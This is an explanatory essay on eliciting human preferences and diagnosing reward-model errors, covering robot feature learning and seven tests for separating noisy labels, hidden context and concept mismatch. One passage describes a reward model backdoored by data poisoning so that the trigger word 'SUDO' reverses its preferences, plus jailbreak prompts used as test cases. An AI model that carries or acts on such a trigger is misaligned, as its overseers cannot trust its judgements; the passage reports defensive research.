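People can bring up concepts that nobody listed in advance if a model asks them open questions. For example, someone who says she likes articles about tennis could explain that she follows the professional tour or wants to improve her serve. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up borderline cases. Some of the 388 participants instead wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples.

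After five minutes of elicitation, GPT-4 predicted each person's answers to new cases. Its predictions were often better when it had asked questions than when people had written descriptions or labelled examples. People also reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. The prediction results are stronger evidence than approval of a summary, because the predictions had to match people's own decisions. But GPT-4 both asked the questions and interpreted the replies. If it and a participant meant different things by "desperate", the test would reveal this only if it included a case where the two meanings led to different answers.

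An AI that has learned from many other people still needs to ask the user what they want. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) concludes that a population can reveal the dimensions on which preferences commonly vary, but not how a particular user wants them applied.

Robots can ask about concepts too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a mug. She keeps the mug upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They model the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

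$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance to the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much she cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she pays to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects her behaviour. If it is close to zero, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the mug.

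The robot looks for features that vary more across a person's demonstrations than they would if she were controlling them. A language model removes those that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells her, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned so far. Seeing the robot's mistakes apparently did not help people the way being told which feature to think about did. Part of the improvement may come from how the learner weighted the demonstrations, since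 it assumed that people had attended to the named feature.

Participants knew all the goals in advance, and the robot always named the right feature. The study therefore shows that a shared concept can direct a person's attention, but it doesn't test whether a robot can discover a concept it lacks.

Demonstrations take physical effort, so *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead had the robot show people two movements that differed in the feature it was unsure about and ask which was better. In another study with 12 people, choosing questions this way improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. But one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise that feature over the others.

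Simulations showed a similar problem. When a single feature was in doubt, focusing questions on that feature improved the learned reward at first, but after the first few questions it got worse. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how she would balance it against the other features. For example, a robot could know that its owner wants the mug kept away from both her laptop and her cat, but not which to risk when it can't avoid both.

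### What if nobody has named the value?

Both robot methods need someone to supply a list of features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) argues that for most real tasks nobody can list every relevant feature in advance. If the rubbish robot has features only for size and shape, it can ask any number of questions about them and still not find out that its owner cares about money. A language model generating the list would probably include money, but generated lists can also omit important features, as the chatbot list omitted truth.

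One reply is that the person can teach the robot the missing feature, as *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu et al., 2020) proposes. The robot first checks whether its existing features can explain a correction, using the estimate of $\beta$ described earlier for the robot arm with the cup. If they can't, it asks the person for feature traces. To teach it about the laptop, she moves the arm from directly above the laptop to a distance she is comfortable with. The robot then trains a small network to output a lower value at each step along the path. A trace with 20 recorded positions supplies 190 ordered pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of information.

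Bobu and colleagues tried six features. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. Four traces were enough for height above the table and distance from the laptop. People with no experience of the method could also teach useful features in a simulator.

Traces work only if the person knows what she was correcting, the robot's sensors record the relevant information, and the feature comes in degrees. She can show distance from a laptop by gradually moving a mug away from it. But a banknote doesn't turn gradually into a receipt, so she would need labelled examples or a description to teach the robot about money. The robot may also ask for a new feature when the correction was merely careless.

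*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) does without a list and describes a robot that learns a reward without assuming any features. With a simulated human teacher, it did better than both a fixed list and feature traces when one or more features were missing, even though the trace method received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. However, Bobu and colleagues found that traces needed less human input than a different method that learned directly from raw data, and produced rewards that generalised better. The results probably depend on the learner and the task. A reward without named features also gives the person no list of concepts to inspect or correct.

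Developers can use a reward based on a list of named concepts alongside one that can use everything the model represents. If the second predicts people's votes much better, as a full reward model did in Movva and colleagues' analysis of feedback, the list has probably left something out. But a small gap would not show that the list is complete, because a value that rarely affects people's choices has little effect on average accuracy.

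The individual choices that the named concepts fail to predict may be more useful than the average. A developer could show these to the people who made them and ask what they were thinking about. If a lesson had included a crumpled banknote, the robot's owner could then have said that it was money. No lesson did, so the robot would have had to ask about objects she had never shown it.

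## Which tests can tell concept mismatch from noisy labels?

When a reward model fails to predict a person's choice, the person may have made a mistake, judged by a concept the model doesn't use, or had information the model lacked. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects people's judgements but isn't part of the model's input. For example, the rubbish robot could have the concept of a useful receipt but lack the information that its owner needs this one to return a jumper.

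More labels average out labelers' slips, and recording the missing information deals with hidden context. Fixing a concept mismatch requires new features, or examples that separate the right concept from the wrong one. Because the fixes differ, a developer needs to know which problem she has, and seven tests can help her find out.

| Test | If the errors are noise | If concepts are mismatched | What the test can miss |
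|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same judge twice | She reverses many of the answers the model got wrong | She repeats them | Mistakes she makes every time; stable hidden context |
| Add labels | Error falls to the level set by judges' slips | Error levels off higher | Concepts that never come apart in the data |
| Look for clusters of errors | Errors are scattered, or gather on close calls | Errors gather on a recognisable kind of case | Clusters nobody recognises |
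| Reword the inputs | Preferences shift in no consistent direction | One kind of rewording keeps changing the model's preference but not people's | Concepts that don't depend on wording |
| Build cases where two concepts disagree | The model errs about as often as elsewhere | The model errs on most of them | Concepts nobody has thought of |
| Compare similarity judgements | The model groups the cases as people do | The model groups them differently | Distinctions the model represents but the reward ignores |
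| Ask what decided the choice | Reasons vary and don't predict further choices | One reason recurs and predicts the model's errors | Reasons that judges can't report or make up afterwards |

### Asking the same judge twice

The developer takes the comparisons the model got wrong, mixes them with others, and gives them to the same judges a few days later in a new order. If a judge slips 5% of the time, she will reverse 95% of her slips the second time. If she has no preference, she will reverse about half her answers. If she was applying a concept the model missed, she will mostly give the same answers.

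In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six cases came up twice in every session, and 404 people gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

People may be less consistent about chatbots. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If a person slips with probability $e$ on each occasion, she agrees with herself with probability

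$$1-2e(1-e),$$

so 68% agreement corresponds to a slip rate of 20%. When people had originally called one answer only slightly better, agreement was 59%.

A change in someone's judgments isn't always noise. Some of the people judging kidney patients relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered most. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

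Inconsistent raters can also give systematically higher or lower scores than consistent ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people wouldn't remove that difference.

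A judge can also apply the wrong concept consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, so researchers need interviews or comparisons between groups of judges to find the difference.

### Does error keep falling as labels are added?

In this test, the developer trains the model on, say, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 labels and measures its error on new comparisons each time. Some of the new comparisons are mislabeled too, so even a perfect model would have some measured error. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) recommends subtracting that error before studying how the rest changes with the number of labels.

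The repeat test gives an estimate of the floor. Suppose judges slip on a share $e$ of the labels, and the model gets a share $m$ of their real preferences wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured error is

$$e(1-m)+m(1-e)=e+m(1-2e).$$

If the curve levels off at 15% and judges make mistakes 5% of the time, then $m=(0.15-0.05)/0.9\approx0.11$. The model is wrong about 11% of people's actual preferences, and more labels of the same kind won't help.

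Even heavy noise shouldn't stop a model from learning. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise may take more data, so a model whose learning curve looks flat may still be improving slowly.

Hidden context or a model that is too small would also make error plateau above the noise floor, so a plateau doesn't prove concept mismatch. If a larger model trained on the same inputs does better, the smaller model's size was at least part of the problem.

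Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of damage from noise. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on data in which he had deliberately reversed some of the labels. Reversing a random 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. At 30%, reversing the labels on the closest comparisons almost eliminated the difference in score between good and bad answers, while reversing those on the clearest comparisons left it largely intact. Developers should therefore plot these score differences as well as accuracy.

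### Do the errors have something in common?

A residual is the difference between what the model predicts and what the judge says. To look for clusters, the developer splits the residuals in half, searches one half for types of cases with many errors, and checks whether those types also have many errors in the other half. Without this check, she would find patterns that are due to chance.

Someone has to decide what counts as a kind of case, which can take a lot of work. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which errors to show a person, who said whether they belonged together. The method was competitive on several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, using 2 to 10% of the available information about which errors belonged to each group.

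Noise can also form clusters. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Noise can also produce a systematic preference in the model. When Wu reversed half the labels, so they contained no information about quality, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A developer who saw that pattern might wrongly conclude that the judges cared about length.

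Checking whether a cluster of disagreements lasts can help distinguish concept mismatch from noisy labels. In a study of political texts in Setswana, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that in every batch, judges confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels. The paper attributes this to indirect criticism, which falls between the two labels. In later batches, judges began to confuse all the labels more often, which suggested that they were working less carefully.

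The direction of the errors can be misleading. In the least-squares example, the errors on vulnerable code averaged zero even though the reviewer had missed half the vulnerabilities.

### A robot that estimates its own confidence

An early test for missing concepts came from robotics. The robot arm that carried a cup estimated how well its features could explain a person's push, and learned little when the answer was "badly". To make this fast enough to use during a task, Bobu and colleagues compared her push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

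$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}.$$

Here $k$ and $\lambda$ are constants. If she pushes straight down and the robot has a feature for height above the table, her push is nearly equal to the gentlest one that would have lowered the cup as far, so the robot's confidence $\hat\beta$ is high. If she twists the cup upright and happens to lower it a little, a much gentler push would have lowered it as far, so $\hat\beta$ is low.

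They first tested the idea on full demonstrations from 12 people. When people kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for, its confidence was low for every goal it could represent. But when people started from a different position, some routes that kept the cup away from their bodies also avoided the laptop. In those cases, the robot concluded with high confidence that the people cared about the laptop.

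In a later study, 12 people corrected the arm as it moved. When the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, it came significantly closer to the intended behaviour by estimating its confidence than by trusting every push. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence doesn't show whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose their movements.

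### Detecting hidden context

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives it a range of scores. If some judges love an answer and others hate it, the range should be wide. In one version, the model learns a mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and a spread $\hat\sigma(a)$ for each answer $a$, and they summarise a dataset by

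$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

One test measures the share of the variation in scores that the model can attribute to the answers themselves. In HH-RLHF, people judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but it fell to 0.53 for the two together because the model had no information about which question each judge had answered.

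No fixed $r^2$ cutoff shows that hidden context must be present. A second version of the method gave 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone, the same as the first version gave for the mixture. The formal definition of hidden context also includes random errors of judgement, so a low $r^2$ could come from noise. To find out, the developer has to guess what information is missing, add it to the input and see whether the errors go away.

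Disagreements between judges can suggest what to add. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found divided preferences on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | Share in the two datasets |
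|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% and 44% |
| Format | 20% and 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% and 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% and 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from differences between people rather than carelessness. But they relied on their own interpretations to identify the causes, and their agreement with each other was moderate (about 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Disagreement between judges also doesn't show that the model's concepts differ from theirs, since two people can mean the same thing by "long" and want answers of different lengths.

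### Rewording without changing the meaning

If two sentences mean the same to people, a reward model should score them about equally. *reWordBench* (2025) found that models with top scores on a standard test became less accurate after small changes that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking of the answers.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model. The researchers altered pairs of answers that four reward models had ranked correctly. For paraphrases, they found the words that most affected each answer's score and had GPT-4o keep replacing them with near-synonyms until the model's preference flipped. They also added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. In another test, they inserted the word "SUDO" into prompts for a model whose training data had been poisoned so that this word reversed its preferences.

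They then used sparse autoencoders to see which features had changed. On comparisons about harmlessness, a small classifier could tell paraphrased pairs from the originals 92 to 95% of the time using these features, but only 51 to 56% of the time using the raw activations. The flips therefore seem to be detectable in the features, though some of the difference may come from GPT-4o's writing style rather than the change in preference.

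The researchers used the features for two repairs. The first turns down the features that became unusually active after the changes, and it restored the right preference in about 95% of the pairs with the "SUDO" trigger. The second learns a correction to the score from all the features, with a training penalty for changing the scores of unaltered answers. It fixed 81 to 100% of the pairs with added warnings, but only about 20 to 65% of the paraphrases about harmlessness and 52 to 82% of those about truthfulness. The researchers tested only pairs they had already flipped, so these figures don't measure how often rewording changes a preference.

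A developer who uses rewording to test for mismatch should try ordinary paraphrases as well as ones chosen to cause trouble. She should also have people judge the new versions, since rewording can make an answer better or worse. A reader might sensibly trust an answer less if it ends with a warning that it may be misleading. One published paraphrase turns a gentle reply about drinking into one that begins with "Wow", and tone matters in a conversation like that.

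People are sensitive to wording too. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, and 16.7% of the time the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0. A reward model that changes its preference under rewording may therefore have learned this from its human raters.

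### Building cases where two concepts disagree

Once the developer suspects a particular confusion, she can construct cases where the two concepts lead to different answers, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. Ten such cases may be enough to tell a mismatch from noise. If random slips cause the model to disagree with judges 10% of the time, the chance of at least eight disagreements in ten is less than one in two million.

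Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. On these prompts the harmful answer is often the more "helpful" one, so helpfulness and harmlessness often favor different answers. A reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. On ordinary questions, the model trained on both was almost as accurate at judging helpfulness as the helpfulness model (68.2% against 72.6%), so an ordinary test would barely have distinguished them.

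This test is the most direct of the seven, but somebody has to think of both concepts first. It can also fail if the constructed cases are so strange that judges don't know how to label them.

### Comparing what people and the model find similar

The developer can also test for a mismatch without using the reward. She takes items from a cluster of errors, such as a crumpled banknote, a receipt and a coin, and asks the judges and the model which is the odd one out. If the model agrees with the judges about as often as the judges agree with each other, it probably has the distinctions they use. If it keeps grouping the banknote with the receipt, it may be sorting things by shape or material.

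The tester should ask about a specific purpose, for example which two objects should be treated alike when tidying up. Otherwise the model may compare the objects on a different but reasonable basis. The model's choices are also safer to use than distances between its embeddings, because low correlations between those distances and typicality ratings may come from the choice of measure.

A good result suggests that new comparisons could correct the reward without new features. It doesn't show that the reward is already correct, because the reward may not use a distinction that the rest of the network represents.

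### Asking judges what decided their choice

The simplest test is to ask people for their reasons, but their explanations are not very reliable. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of them never noticed it.

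Many then justified the swapped answer. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate" when shown it instead. In other trials, people didn't report the swap but described the answer they had originally chosen, so some explanations preserved the original reason.

The participants were reading unfamiliar text and couldn't see both answers when they explained themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people always invent their reasons. A developer should ask judges for their reasons while both answers are still visible, then check each reason by using it to predict the judge's next choices. If a judge says she rejected a plan because it wasted money, we would expect her to reject other plans that waste money.

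### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an assistant writes plans for tidying a room, and a reward model scores them. On 8% of new comparisons, the reward model gives the higher score to the plan the judge rejected. The developer thinks the main cause is noise with 60% probability, hidden context with 25% and concept mismatch with 15%. Mismatch here includes cases where the network can make a distinction but the reward doesn't reflect it. The numbers are illustrative.

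After each test, she multiplies the probability of each cause by the chance of that result if that cause were the right one, then rescales the three products to add up to 100%. After the repeat test, for example, the products are $0.60\times0.1=0.060$ for noise, $0.25\times0.7=0.175$ for hidden context and $0.15\times0.9=0.135$ for mismatch.

| Result | Chance of the result under noise / hidden context / mismatch | Noise | Hidden context | Mismatch |
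|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Judges repeat 88% of the answers the model got wrong | 0.1 / 0.7 / 0.9 | 16% | 47% | 36% |
| Twice as many labels leave the error at 8% | 0.4 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 9% | 51% | 40% |
| Errors cluster on plans that throw away paper | 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 | 3% | 43% | 54% |
| Telling the model who is judging and which receipts they need lowers the error only to 7% | 0.8 / 0.3 / 0.8 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
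| Rewording descriptions of crumpled paper changes the model's preference but not people's | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| The model errs on most pairs where "crumpled" and "unwanted" favour different plans | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.8 | under 1% | 7% | 93% |
| In odd-one-out questions, the model separates banknotes from receipts as people do | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.4 | 1% | 13% | 86% |
| Judges say they were trying to save money or tickets | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.6 | under 1% | 11% | 88% |

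The repeat test is the main way to rule out noise. It can't separate hidden context from mismatch, because a judge who lacks the receipts she needs will give the same answer next week. The developer has evidence of mismatch over hidden context only if most of the errors remain after the missing information is supplied.

Adding labels gives only weak evidence against noise, because measured error stops falling once it reaches the rate of the judges' slips. The odd-one-out result makes mismatch slightly less likely, but it also suggests that the network represents the distinction it needs. The developer should next collect comparisons involving crumpled banknotes and tickets, and check whether the errors on new examples disappear.

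The final 88% is too high. Multiplying the chances is valid only if each result is new evidence, but the developer built her test pairs from the same cluster of errors she had already counted. Without those pairs, the probability of mismatch would be 73%. She also considered only three causes, and a reward model that is too small could produce several of the same results.

### Concepts the judges don't have

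None of these tests can reveal a concept that the human judges lack. Suppose a team of code reviewers has never heard of buffer overflows. They give the same ratings when asked twice, and a reward model trained on enough of their ratings can predict them almost perfectly, leaving almost no residuals to examine. Nobody builds a test case with an overflow, and no reviewer mentions one as a reason.

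Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a model of labelling that makes the difficulty clear. The label that judge $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+d_j+b_i+\varepsilon_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true value and $d_j$ is an error that comes from the item itself. The term $b_i$ is the judge's own lasting tendency, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is passing noise. Asking the same judge again helps to estimate $\varepsilon$, and comparing judges helps to estimate how their tendencies differ. But $\mu_j$ and $d_j$ always appear together, so if every reviewer overlooks the same flaw, their ratings can't show how much of the sum is error.

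Holding back some of the ratings as a test set doesn't help tell concept mismatch from noisy labels. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that when the same mechanism labels all the data, the test set contains the same systematic errors, and high accuracy may only mean that the model has learned those errors. A human simulator would also score well on this test, because it reproduces the raters' errors.

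The similarity test comes closest to an exception. If the model has learned about overflows from other data, it may treat two blocks of code as different when every reviewer considers them alike. The reviewers would then know that the model makes a distinction they don't, but not what the distinction is or whether it matters. To find out, they would need evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgement, such as what happens when someone attacks the running program.
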